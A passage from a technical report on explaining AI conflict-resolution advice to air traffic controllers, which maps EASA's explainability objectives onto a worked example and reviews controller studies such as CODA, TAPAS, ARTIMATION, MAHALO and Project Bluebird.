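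Controllers can also lose trust in a tool by watching it work, sometimes rightly. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one participant in the study by Procter and colleagues described an "increasing amount of negativity" towards it. Controllers in the study could distrust an agent that was safe and transparent if it fell short of their professional standards. In that case the developer should improve how the agent controls traffic, because a better explanation would only make its poor work easier to see.

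### From controllers' answers to EASA's objectives

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper sets ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, for explaining a system to its end users. Five concern what to explain, and the others deal mainly with detail, timing and validity.

Under EXP-10, the applicant characterises the need for explanation of each output relevant to the user's task. For the advisory tool, these outputs would include the conflict marking, the proposed turn and the predicted distance. The interviews suggest recording the situation alongside each output, because the need changes with the situation even when the output stays the same. A controller who would have made the same turn may need only the marked aircraft, while one who would have turned left needs to know about C. EASA names both the controller and the room supervisor as intended recipients of explanations, so the supervisor's needs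 belong in this analysis too.

EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous in form. EASA expects users to perceive an explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. Explanations often fail this requirement by using short codes. Controllers who reviewed the CODA prototype said they needed to know what its task labels meant.

EXP-12 requires a relevant explanation, which EASA defines as one that the recipient can use to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. This is a more demanding test than asking whether controllers like an explanation. EASA lists six things that an explanation might contain:

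- **The goal.** The turn should keep A and B apart with little delay. Controllers can usually infer this, so it needs few words.
- **The context and assumptions of training.** If the training data contained few crossings at 120 degrees, controllers should learn this in a course. They can't do much with it while two aircraft are converging.
- **The reasoning.** EASA would accept either the logic behind the result or the steps and the weight of each factor. Controllers need the logic, such as "a left turn would bring B too close to C".
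- **The elements of the situation that the system considered.** Marking the relevant aircraft on the radar screen covers most of this.
- **Trade-offs.** The tool may have accepted a longer route in order to save fuel, and a controller who knows this can decide whether to make the same choice.
- **The sources of the data.** These matter most when they disagree or are out of date.

EASA's six contents are mostly about how the system arrived at its advice. The CODA workshops led to a more practical set of questions: what changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it. EASA's list barely covers the last two. For B, the controller would want to know when the turn must begin and whether they can still change the plan afterwards. Veyrié and colleagues report that the CODA participants did not ask for richer or more frequent explanations,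 but the participants were discussing support tasks, where a bad decision does less harm than in a conflict.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover a need that no card mentioned. EASA requires elsewhere that the tool monitor its own inputs, outputs and confidence. EXP-19 requires that end users be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action, and EXP-18 requires that their training and instructions include procedures for handling the monitoring results. Controllers are unlikely to ask about a fault they don't know exists, so a specification cannot rely on interviews alone.

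Suppose the tool's wind data is 20 minutes old. If the message is only "data degraded", the controller has to work out what is affected. With "Wind data old: do not use proposed turns", they know what to do, provided that they learned the same procedure in training. Controllers also need a procedure for when the tool's confidence drops, say from 97% to 80%. Without one, each controller would have to invent their own threshold. It would be simpler for the tool to withhold the turn below an agreed minimum and show that it has done so. As EASA points out, a warning about a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, but in this case the user should trust the tool less.

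### Why this and not that

Fennedy and colleagues, drawing on a review by Miller, call explanations that compare a result with an alternative "contrastive." The alternative the controller has in mind, called the foil, determines which facts belong in the answer, because a good contrastive explanation has to identify a difference between the two options. For example, C is relevant if the controller asks why B should not turn left, but not if the controller asks why B should not climb.

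Controllers don't normally tell the tool which alternative, or foil, they have in mind. A team can find the likely ones by asking controllers to solve recorded conflicts before they see the tool's advice. If 11 out of 20 would turn B left, six would climb it and three would descend it, the tool should be able to explain its advice in comparison with each of those options. Agent Mallard, the rule-based design by Kent and colleagues, could report the tactics it rejected. For a neural network, separate software would have to test the alternatives.

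For example, suppose the makers of the advisory tool have corrected the fault that led to the loss of separation between A and B. The tool now allows 40 seconds for the controller's decision, the radio call and the pilot's response. That leaves less room, so it proposes a turn of 30 degrees instead of 25. B flies heading 030 for just under two minutes, then 330 until it is back on its track. The two aircraft pass 5.7 miles apart, and the plan still works if B starts turning up to 90 seconds after the advisory appears.

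C is still 8 miles west of B. A fourth aircraft, D, is now flying along the same track as B, 3 miles ahead of it and 1,000 feet higher, at 36,000 feet. Nothing is in the way at 34,000 feet. The controller's explanation could read:

> Aircraft B should start a right turn to heading 030 by 10:01:30, then turn to heading 330 to rejoin its route. It would pass 5.7 nautical miles behind A. Turning left 5° instead would bring it within 4.6 nautical miles of C, and climbing would bring it into conflict with D, which is 3 nautical miles ahead at 36,000 feet. Descending to 34,000 feet would keep it clear of traffic but use more fuel.

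The controller can check every line against the radar screen. B can't climb because it would reach D's level only 3 miles behind D, and would have to pass through that level to climb further. The left turn fails because, after the 40-second delay, it would bring B within 4.6 miles of C by the time B crossed A's track.

The descent, by contrast, would be safe, and the tool ranked it lower only to save fuel. Procter and Rouncefield note that controllers also try to keep the number of instructions low, which reduces work for themselves and for pilots. The turn takes three instructions: heading 030, heading 330, and resume the route. The descent takes two, one to go down and one to come back up. A busy controller might reasonably reject the turn and descend B. The explanation would still have served its purpose, because it distinguished options that were unsafe because of traffic from those ranked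 lower to save fuel.

An engineer studying the same advisory would look for different evidence:

| Question | Controller's explanation | Engineer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why act at all? | A and B will pass 2.8 miles apart | The recorded positions and speeds, and the conflict detector's output |
| Why not turn left? | B would come within 4.6 miles of C | The scores for left and right turns, with C present and with C deleted |
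| Why not climb? | D is 3 miles ahead at 36,000 feet | The score for a climb, with D present and with D deleted |
| Why not descend? | It would use more fuel | The penalties for fuel and extra distance that the developers set for training |
| How long is the advice good for? | Until 10:01:30 | The assumed 40-second delay, and the results for longer delays |
| Is the tool working properly? | A warning and an instruction if it is not | The software version, the confidence figure and the results of every self-check |

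The two columns can differ. If deleting D doesn't raise the score for a climb, something other than D is keeping it low. On another day, with nothing at 36,000 feet, the tool might still not propose a climb, and the engineer would need to find out why.

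## Decide when to explain and in how much detail

The controller's explanation for aircraft B's turn, which compares it with a left turn, a climb and a descent, is 74 words long. At four words a second, an ordinary pace for silent reading, it takes about 18 seconds to read, during which the controller isn't watching the other traffic. A shorter text would save time but might leave out C, the aircraft that makes a left turn unsafe. EASA treats this as a trade-off, because too much detail takes up attention, too little may keep the user from understanding, and either can make the interaction less efficient. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who leads human performance management at the Austrian service provider Austro Control, told CANSO, the providers' trade association, in an interview that automation should give people time and clarity, and that it is decoration if it doesn't.

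### How long the controller has

A design team can work out how much text is affordable by counting back from the moment when A and B would lose separation. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, the distance between them falls to 5 miles when

(40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)² = 25

This gives t ≈ 4.9 minutes, or 10:04:53 if the advisory appears at 10:00:00. A 1,000-foot climb at 1,000 feet a minute takes one minute, so B would have to start it by 10:03:53, about 3.9 minutes after the advisory. Aircraft D is 1,000 feet above, so B can't climb, but a descent at the same rate has the same deadline. The proposed turn has an earlier deadline, 10:01:30.

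The controller has to decide before then. In the recorded case, B started to turn 21 seconds after the controller's acceptance: 4 seconds before the radio call, 6 for the instruction and readback, and 11 for the crew to respond.

| | Turn to heading 030 | Descent to 34,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| B must start by | 10:01:30 | 10:03:53 |
| Controller must accept by | 10:01:09 | 10:03:32 |
| Time to read and decide | 69 seconds | 212 seconds |

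The controller cannot spend all 69 seconds on B. Suppose the sector contains 12 other aircraft and the controller looks at each for two seconds every minute. That takes about 28 of the 69 seconds, and calls with other pilots might take another 20. Reading the full explanation would use nearly all of the remaining 20 or so, leaving almost no time to compare it with the radar screen. A controller who reads everything and then checks C and D will probably miss the turn and have to use the descent.

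The calculation also exposes a flaw in the text itself, which gives 10:01:30 as the deadline. That is when the aircraft must start turning, so a controller who accepts the turn at 10:01:25 is already too late. The display should give the controller's own deadline and stop offering the turn once it has passed. A shorter version could read:

> Accept by 10:01:09: B right 030, then 330. 5.7 miles behind A. C blocks left turn, D blocks climb. Descent clear.

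This takes about 5 seconds to read and leaves about 15 for checking. It omits the distances to C and D and the reason the tool ranked the descent lower.

### Adjusting the detail

Under EXP-13, the applicant defines how detailed explanations should be, taking into account the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. The situation is the easiest to handle. EASA wants concise explanations when time is short and allows more detailed ones when the workload is low, and the applicant can use a time budget like the one above to set a word limit.

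Adjusting explanations to expertise is harder, because a controller can be an expert on the traffic and a novice with the tool. Someone who has worked the sector for 20 years but first used the tool last week can see at a glance why C matters, but doesn't know that the tool tends to suggest right turns. A trainee who has used the tool since the first simulator session may know it better than the traffic. A single setting from "novice" to "expert" would give one of them the wrong explanation.

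EASA also suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may ask for more. Controllers with low trust probably wouldn't ask for more, since five of the eight whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed saw no use for explanations when they doubted the system. Users who trust the system may plausibly accept less, but shortening explanations as trust grows is risky because the controllers least inclined to question a bad turn would also have the least information on the screen to make them question it. Trust could justify leaving out background, but not C, D or the deadline.

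EXP-14 covers customisation, where the system offers it. EASA describes three approaches: the designer sets a default, users choose a level in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits the designer sets. If users choose, a controller who takes over a desk mid-shift may find an unfamiliar display with several conflicts already on it. Linking the setting to each controller's login would prevent this, but the executive controller and the planner might then see different explanations for the same turn. A minimum level of explanation that nobody can switch off seems sensible.

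Automatic adaptation could change the display just as traffic builds up. Veyrié and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in CODA, their prototype assistant, where the software adjusts how much initiative it takes. It rates traffic as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now (Xc) and in the near future (Xp), and combines the ratings:

S = wc·Xc + wp·Xp

The two weights add up to 1. CODA calculates similar scores for the load of routine tasks and, when it has reliable data, for the controller's mental state. It acts on the highest score. It prevents rapid switching by using a higher threshold for stepping up than for stepping back down, and by requiring the score to stay past the threshold for a minimum time.

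The same method could control the length of explanations. With equal weights, medium current traffic and high expected traffic give a score of 2.5. If the tool shortened explanations at 2.4 and lengthened them again at 1.8, they would stay short when the score dropped to 2. With a single threshold at 2.4, the long explanations would return at once and disappear again when the next few aircraft arrived.

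### A method based on reading time

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a design method that assigns a reading time to each level of detail. The paper applies the method to an assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft use the single runway at Alicante in Spain. Construal level theory is a psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly, in terms of general features and goals, and about near events in concrete detail. An event can be distant in time, in space or socially, or because it seems unlikely.

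The designers started from a six-level scheme for military command systems, which ranges from a 10-second summary to a full record that takes more than an hour to study. They analysed how tower controllers sequence aircraft, identified the information needed for each decision, and sorted it into levels. They then adapted the levels and reading times to the tower, showed the design to controllers, and removed unnecessary levels, which left four. The last column applies these four levels to B.

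| Time to take in | Runway assistant | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | At once: A and B marked as a conflict, C and D marked as relevant |
| Under 10 seconds | The change in the sequence and the main reason | At once: the short text above |
| Under 1 minute | The data and steps that led to the change | On request: the distances for each alternative, the fuel trade-off, the age of the wind data |
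| 1 to 5 minutes | A log of all sequence changes, for review after operations | After the shift: a replay of the conflict, with what the tool proposed and what the controller did |

The times are design targets, and validation so far consists of early sessions with simple prototypes. They are still useful for B because they show that the third level doesn't fit into the 20 seconds available for the turn. It has to wait for a quieter moment, which is when the designers expect tower controllers to use it.

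The value of the psychological theory is less clear. If people think concretely about near events, a controller with a minute left should want concrete details, yet the scheme offers the least information at the busiest times. Making the short text concrete would reconcile the two. "C blocks left turn" takes no longer to read than "optimised for safety and efficiency", and the controller can check it.

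The runway assistant's short text partly fails this test. A learned model estimates when each arrival will land, and an optimiser finds the order that finishes all the landings and take-offs soonest. The designers considered several ways to explain an aircraft's position in the order and chose the simplest, its expected time on the runway. If two aircraft swap places because one has slowed down, the short text gives the new order and times but not the change of speed, so a controller has to open the next level to find out why they swapped.

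### Before, during or after the action

EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when an explanation becomes available, and EXP-16 requires that users can get an explanation, or more detail, on request. EASA advises explaining an action beforehand if it will affect the operation or might startle the user. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. Information with a long-term effect can be given during the action, but the more an action concerns short-term tactics, the more the information about it should come beforehand.

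When a tool only advises, timing the explanation is simple because nothing happens until the controller accepts the advice. Timing matters more if the tool itself sends the turn instruction to aircraft B by data link (EASA's Level 2A). The controller then needs notice early enough to stop the message, since correcting a turn that has begun takes another instruction and another readback.

EASA also lists cases in which the explanation can come afterwards. The first is a time-critical situation, where EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one. Conflict resolution is both tactical and time-critical, so the two pieces of advice contradict each other here. EASA gives no figure for "time-critical", so the applicant should set one. For B at 10:00:00, there is time for the short text. If the tool first detected the conflict at 10:04:00, with 53 seconds left, the controller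 would need an instruction immediately and the reasons later.

Training can reduce how much explanation the screen has to show. EASA calls the knowledge users gain from training "latent explainability", because they can use it to work out for themselves why the system did something. A controller who has learned that the tool ranks turns above descents to save fuel doesn't need to read this with every advisory. If the service provider changes the fuel penalty, controllers should hear about it before the shift. But training can't cover where C is today. A workable approach is to teach what is true of all advisories and display what is specific to the current one.

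### How much notice controllers want

Two of the eight controllers who reviewed CODA gave figures for timing, in the last of three workshops. Veyrié and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with four en-route controllers in November 2023, then two-hour workshops with two more in July 2024 and the last two that October. All eight had more than 15 years' experience. The researchers took structured notes and grouped the comments into themes, but did not measure performance.

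In CODA's most active mode, the assistant takes over a routine task unless the controller vetoes it. The prototype allowed five seconds for a veto, which the controllers called "much too short". They said ten seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it. This may help more than the extra seconds. A controller who glances at the assistant once a minute, at random, has a 1 in 12 chance of looking during a five-second window and a 1 in 4 chance of looking during a 15-second one. An alert would improve those odds, but a long radio call could still last longer than the window.

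The controllers wanted a timeline of changes in how much CODA does, covering the past and next five or six minutes, because these changes affect a strategy they plan about five minutes ahead. Three minutes was "uncomfortable". The advisory for B appears less than five minutes before the loss of separation, near the lower end of that range. However, the controllers were talking about support tasks and might want more notice of a conflict.

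CODA's rules would not have let it handle A and B at all. They leave conflict detection, conflict resolution and emergencies to the controller, and exclude any flight in a suspected conflict. The purpose of an instruction matters as well as its type. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. Hunger and Theis, writing about a "digital controller" developed at the German Aerospace Center, point out that a simple flight can become complex when conditions around it change. A routine task can also be badly timed, for instance when the controller is deliberately delaying an instruction to keep options open. The software may have no information about that plan, so the display has to show whether the controller or the software is currently responsible for each task, and the controller must be able to take a task back without giving a reason.

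The controllers favoured selective explanations. CODA displays a short notice when a task changes hands or when it proposes a change, and keeps the detailed reasons in a panel the controller can open. The controllers found the word "FATIGUE" sufficient for the assistant's estimate of their own condition, provided they could look up the measurements. They also suggested a symbol beside any value that CODA had changed. One comment was, "You don't want to lose time by checking". These preferences still need testing in realistic work. According to CODA's project news, its later workshop and simulations took the concept from the first to the second of nine technology readiness levels.

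### Planning tomorrow's traffic and separating today's

Time pressure differs greatly between jobs in air traffic management. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report testing two prototypes in the European project TAPAS, one for planning traffic flows a day ahead and the other for resolving conflicts. Spanish operational staff used each for three days in simulations.

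The planning prototype identified sectors where demand would exceed capacity and proposed delaying flights on the ground or capping their altitude. A neural network chose the measures, and a decision tree trained to imitate it supplied arguments for and against each choice. The planners found the explanations appropriate but thought the tool displayed too much, such as how the solution developed at each step of the calculation. They expected that detail to be more useful for certification and training. They preferred to see the effect on each sector, with totals such as the number of flights affected, and to trace a total to individual flights.

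The conflict prototype looked 10 minutes ahead, recalculated every 30 seconds and ranked possible clearances. It displayed facts about the conflict and the proposals, but no account of how the model had chosen them. The controllers said they mainly needed five items, which for B would be:

- **The aircraft involved:** A and B.
- **The time to the conflict:** 4 minutes 53 seconds.
- **The closest distance without action:** 2.8 miles.
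- **The best solution:** turn B right to heading 030.
- **When to resume the route:** about 3 minutes 45 seconds after the turn begins.

The controllers wanted a single solution by default, with others on request. The researchers first put the information on a separate screen, then moved it to the radar screen, where the controllers found it very useful.

C and D are not on this list. Most of the controllers thought that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because the warnings often came late and they could rely on their own experience. This is good evidence that long texts don't suit the job, but weaker evidence against naming C and D, because the controllers had no version with such explanations to compare. The two prototypes also used different algorithms and displays, so the difference between planners and controllers may not be due to time pressure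 alone.

*TAPAS*, a project summary from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, seems to conclude the opposite. It finds that controllers need to understand the AI's solutions more deeply than operators whose work is not safety-critical. Both findings can be right, because controllers need to understand B's turn well but have little time to read about it. Most of their understanding therefore has to come from training, experience and the radar screen.

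### Explanations that nobody opens

The weakness of explanations on request is that controllers need them most when traffic is heavy and the conflict is unusual, which is when they have the least time to open them. TAPAS gives this objection some support, since its users appreciated explanations during training but hardly looked at them again once they understood the tool's approach.

Perhaps the users stopped looking because they had already learned what they needed. That is probably true for routine advisories, and it is what EASA means by latent explainability. It is less reassuring after a software update or in traffic the training did not cover, because nothing then prompts controllers to check what they know about the tool.

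EASA says that explanation should come after a time-critical situation, which is sound when only seconds remain. But a replay after the shift comes too late to stop B from turning towards C, and can only help with later conflicts.

Valle and colleagues found that users valued seeing a solution's impact before they decided, apparently more than they valued explanations. For B, the tool could draw the proposed path on the radar screen and show how close B would come to A. The controller could see this at a glance, without opening anything. The controller could also see whether the path ran too close to C, even if the tool had failed to take C into account.

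The designer can also have the tool automatically display a reason when its advice differs from what most controllers would do. If the tool advises turning B right but 11 out of 20 controllers would turn it left, the tool should display "C blocks left turn". If 19 out of 20 would make the same right turn as the tool, the reason can stay hidden. This rule would not help when the tool and most controllers make the same mistake, so it cannot replace the permanent markings on relevant aircraft.

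Earlier advice would give controllers more time to read. With the 10-minute look-ahead used in TAPAS, A and B would appear on the list about five minutes sooner. But an error of 10 knots in B's predicted speed makes its predicted position wrong by about 0.8 miles after 5 minutes and 1.7 miles after 10, so the tool would propose more unnecessary turns, each with its own explanation to read. As a compromise, the tool could mark the pair early but hold back the proposed turn until the prediction is more certain.

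## Test the explanations with controllers

Researchers have tested explanations of AI advice on controllers only a few times, in small simulations, and mostly by asking for their opinions. The results look discouraging. In one experiment, every experienced controller preferred the display without an explanation, and in a larger one, adding explanations made no significant difference overall. But neither experiment was designed to test whether explanations lead to safer decisions, which a provider buying the tool for aircraft A and B would want to know.

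### A bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

The EU-funded project ARTIMATION tested three ways of displaying the solution to a conflict. The experiment took place at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse with 11 experts and 10 students (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). (These two numbers are swapped in the abstract.) Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave for their first control centres.

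The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths and scores each set by the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns. It keeps mostly the best sets, combines and alters them, and repeats this for many rounds. The algorithm doesn't learn from data, so the experiment can't show how well controllers would understand a neural network.

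Each participant used three displays:

- **The bare solution**, which the researchers called the "black box", showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- **The heat map** added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict.
- **The storyboard** showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a last workable solution for a controller who delayed.

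For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the display for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and filled in a questionnaire. Participants saw three conflicts with each display, the first for practice, and the researchers varied the order. Participants had no other traffic to control.

| Questionnaire measure | All 21 participants | The 11 experts |
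|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Bare solution above heat map (p = 0.033) and storyboard (p < 0.001) | Bare solution above heat map (p = 0.021) and storyboard (p = 0.002) |
| Ease of use | Bare solution above storyboard (p = 0.049) | Bare solution above storyboard (p < 0.001) |
| Understanding | Bare solution above storyboard (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |

Trust did not differ significantly between displays. In the interviews afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the bare solution. So did six of the ten students, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Because the researchers made so many comparisons, the results close to p = 0.05 are weak evidence, but the experts' preference is hard to dismiss.

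The heat map and the storyboard don't seem to have helped participants understand the algorithm's solutions. When asked whether they understood why the algorithm had produced its solution, participants gave an average of 3.44 out of 5 for hard conflicts, whichever display they had used. For easy conflicts, the averages were 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22. These figures need some caution because they seem to describe nine people, perhaps nine of the experts, rather than all 21. Nearly all the averages in the paper's tables are multiples of one-ninth (3.44 is 31/9).

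Experienced controllers also raised an objection that neither display addressed. They often move several aircraft a little so that no single flight takes all the disruption, but the algorithm tended to move fewer, and the controllers couldn't tell which criteria had led it to do so. Some of the students began to doubt their own solution when the tool's was different.

The researchers also recorded brain activity. They used an index that compares the left and right sides of the front of the brain and is supposed to show whether a person is drawn to something. Experts scored higher with the storyboard than with the bare solution, even though they said they preferred the bare solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that habit biased the experts' stated preference. But the difference in scores was not significant (p = 0.088), so it may be noise.

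### A second paper on the same people

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) is much more favourable to the heat map, reporting that it reduced mental workload and made participants more willing to use the tool. However, the two papers almost certainly studied the same participants, so this result is weaker support than one from new participants would be. Both describe 11 experts aged 34 to 51, seven of them instructors, and 10 students aged 20 to 26, with the same numbers of men and women in each group. The school, the simulator and the algorithm are also the same, and the data come from ARTIMATION's own archive.

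The second paper leaves out the storyboard and compares only the heat map with the bare solution. It measures workload from brain activity, as the ratio of one rhythm at the front of the head to another further back. The difference between displays was significant (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034). It accounted for about 22% of the variation within each person's readings, but only 1.6% of the total variation in the index, because readings varied far more between people than within each person. A lower reading with the heat map could mean that it made the solution easier to check, or that people checked the solution less.

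The finding on willingness to use the tool (p = 0.048) is harder to accept. It combines two questionnaire items, whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its display. The 2024 paper combined the same two items and found the bare solution significantly *more* acceptable than the heat map. If both findings rest on the same answers, they can't both be right. Someone may have swapped the labels of the two displays in one of the analyses, in which case the workload finding might also need reversing. The project's data are public, so another team could check.

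Until somebody does, it seems best to treat the two papers as one experiment with a disputed result. The interviews favour the earlier version, and the second paper reports that the experts ultimately preferred the bare solution. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, although every participant drew a solution and software could have calculated how far apart it kept the aircraft.

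### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, another EU-funded project, varied the advice as well as the explanation. It tested conformance, or how closely an advisory matches the way the individual controller would have solved the problem. An earlier project, MUFASA, had shown 16 controllers their own past solutions disguised as the computer's advice. The controllers accepted these solutions more often than other advice and responded to them faster.

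In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after dropping two for faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The advice came in three styles: personal, based on the controller's own solutions; group, based on everyone's; and optimised, which ignored the controllers' preferences.

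There were also three levels of explanation. The first showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third added text that included the tool's target distance between the two aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

| Site and conflict | Effect of style on agreement | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Distance the optimised advice aimed for |
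|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, tracks at 68 degrees | p = 0.003 | Optimised, over personal and group | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, tracks at 134 degrees | Not significant | None | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, tracks at 68 degrees | p < 0.001 | Personal and optimised, over group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, tracks at 134 degrees | p < 0.001 | Personal and group, over optimised | 10.5 miles |

Style mattered in three of the four cases, but controllers did not always favour the "personal" advice, partly because the label was unreliable. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, and the researchers had only six solutions per conflict to work out a personal style. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own than the supposedly personal advice. In all three cases, controllers tended to agree more with advice that seemed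 more similar to their own, which supports the general idea of conformance better than it supports this way of building it in.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which oversaw MAHALO, also says conformance reduces workload. That effect appeared in only one of the four cases (p = 0.044), and in that case no two styles differed significantly.

The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable as explanation increased. Westin and colleagues explain this convincingly. Suppose a controller likes to keep crossing aircraft 8 miles apart. If the screen shows only a line for aircraft B's turn, the controller may well accept it. If it also shows that B will pass 5.7 miles from A, the controller sees that the margin is smaller than they like and turns B further. The explanation has reduced agreement by helping the controller understand the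 proposed turn.

A follow-up comparison fits this account. In the second Italian conflict, with the full text on the screen, controllers whose usual margin was close to the tool's typically left the tool's margin unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles (p < 0.001). The same analysis found 11 significant differences between the two groups. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four cases make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance, so the pattern is probably real but some of the individual differences are not.

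### Charts that explain a delay

ARTIMATION also looked at a less urgent task, predicting how late a flight will take off. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Jmoona, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used SHAP, LIME and DALEX to show controllers which inputs had raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction into shares, as in the earlier example of weather and a runway queue. The charts showed factors that added to the delay as red bars, factors that reduced it as green bars, and the predicted delay in blue.

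The tools did well on the technical test: they reproduced the model's behaviour and could explain individual predictions. Controllers found DALEX the most usable, but Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers criticised all three tools for failing to convey the "operational relevance" of the factors they displayed.

Suppose a chart attributes 4 minutes of a 14-minute delay to the hour of the day. The chart may describe the model accurately, because the model has learned that flights at 8 a.m. leave late. But a controller can't change the hour, and would rather know what causes the delay at that time, such as a queue for de-icing. Changing the chart's appearance wouldn't add this information, because it is not among the model's inputs. The developer may have to change the model, or link its inputs to something controllers recognise.

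### Why controllers preferred less

Fennedy and colleagues cite a second study, by Pushparaj and colleagues, in which controllers also preferred no explanation. This preference could have several causes, each requiring a different fix.

The explanations may have had the wrong content. The take-off charts are the clearest case, but the heat map has the same weakness. It showed which paths the algorithm had tried, while the experts wanted to know why the algorithm moved so few aircraft. The heat map also coloured a path red if it brought aircraft within 7 miles of each other, so it would have marked B's turn as a bad option even though the turn keeps the required 5 miles.

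The controllers themselves gave added work as the reason. They said that a solution without an explanation let them decide faster, that the heat map hid information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard could distract them from other traffic. The experiment gave them one conflict at a time and up to a minute to study it, so the burden would presumably be greater in a real sector. Hurter and colleagues recommend giving no explanation at all when a controller has to decide very quickly. That goes further than their evidence, because they did not test a short explanation such as "C blocks left turn", which takes a second to read and covers nothing on the screen.

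Small samples can explain some of the results but not others. With 14 or 18 people, a comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, so MAHALO could have missed a modest benefit of explanation. But the small sample in Toulouse doesn't explain why all 11 experts preferred the bare solution. If each had picked one of the three displays at random, that would have happened about once in 177,000 trials. The sample does limit how far their preference applies to controllers elsewhere, most of whom are not instructors.

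It's also possible that the controllers didn't need an explanation. Most participants in Toulouse saw little use for the AI's help with only two aircraft, and MAHALO's conflicts all involved two aircraft heading for the same point at the same level. An experienced controller can see what is wrong in such a conflict and how to fix it. Most controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues likewise declined explanations of advice they agreed with. But lack of need can't be the only reason, because participants in Toulouse thought the heat map and the storyboard *less* useful for complicated conflicts, where the need should be greater.

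Even the "black box" display would draw aircraft B's turn, number the instructions and print 5.7 miles, which is most of what a controller needs to check that the turn is safe. The experts were therefore choosing between a useful display and the same display with much more information added, and they had had very little practice with the additions.

Wrong content and added work together seem to explain the Toulouse result best, with lack of need contributing in the simple conflicts. A provider could tell these three explanations apart with a fairly cheap experiment. Controllers would see B's turn alone, with "C blocks left turn", or with an equally short but useless line such as "solution 14 of 60". If content matters, the useful line should lead to better decisions than the useless one. If the added reading is the problem, both lines should do harm in heavy traffic. If controllers don't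 need the information, the useful line should make no difference even when C is hard to spot.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, began with what controllers look for. Procter and colleagues ran sessions with two agents, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon. The display marked the relevant aircraft and, where the agent had one, its plan, and controllers said aloud what they thought of it. The findings are preliminary and consist of comments, without counts or scores. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part.

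The markings let controllers diagnose some of Hawk's mistakes, such as treating a very slow catch-up as a threat. Controllers had less success with the aircraft that Hawk kept on a vector for too long. Because Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, it had no plan to display, and controllers had to guess its intentions from a list of past instructions.

Falcon displays a complete plan, which controllers appreciated, but they found it harder to read. One said, "it is a lot to interpret". The difficulty comes from how Falcon works. It first looks for the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the traffic in its way. It then adds the traffic in the way of *those* aircraft, and so on, and adjusts all the plans together.

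Suppose C, the aircraft 8 miles west of B, is in conflict with a fifth aircraft, E, further west. Falcon might turn B to give C room to avoid E, although B and E will never come near each other. The controller would have to follow the chain from B to C to E to understand B's turn. Five aircraft also form ten pairs, any of which may have influenced the result. A complete picture of Falcon's plan is therefore accurate but slow to read. Marking only the link that caused B's turn might help, if the software can identify one.

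Understanding an agent did not make controllers trust it. The display showed them that the agent's decisions often fell short of good controlling, which gave them better grounds for distrust. A trial that measured success by rising trust would have counted the display as a failure.

Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues where an existing tool tends to mislead them. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers draw on their knowledge of how the tool works, compare it with other tools, and are trained never to rely on tools alone. An explanation adds to only part of this, and most of the rest takes time to learn.

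Controllers work more cautiously beside a newly qualified colleague than beside a long-standing one, but they still have some basis for trust because they know what training and tests the newcomer has passed. An AI agent has no such qualification, and part of Project Bluebird has been an attempt to create one.

### Giving agents the trainees' exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the first course NATS gives trainee controllers to test AI agents. The course is based on requirements set by the British regulator. Trainees spend five months on it and are graded on six competencies. Agents are graded on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not on communication or human factors. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but their developers can't see the three half-hour exam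 exercises.

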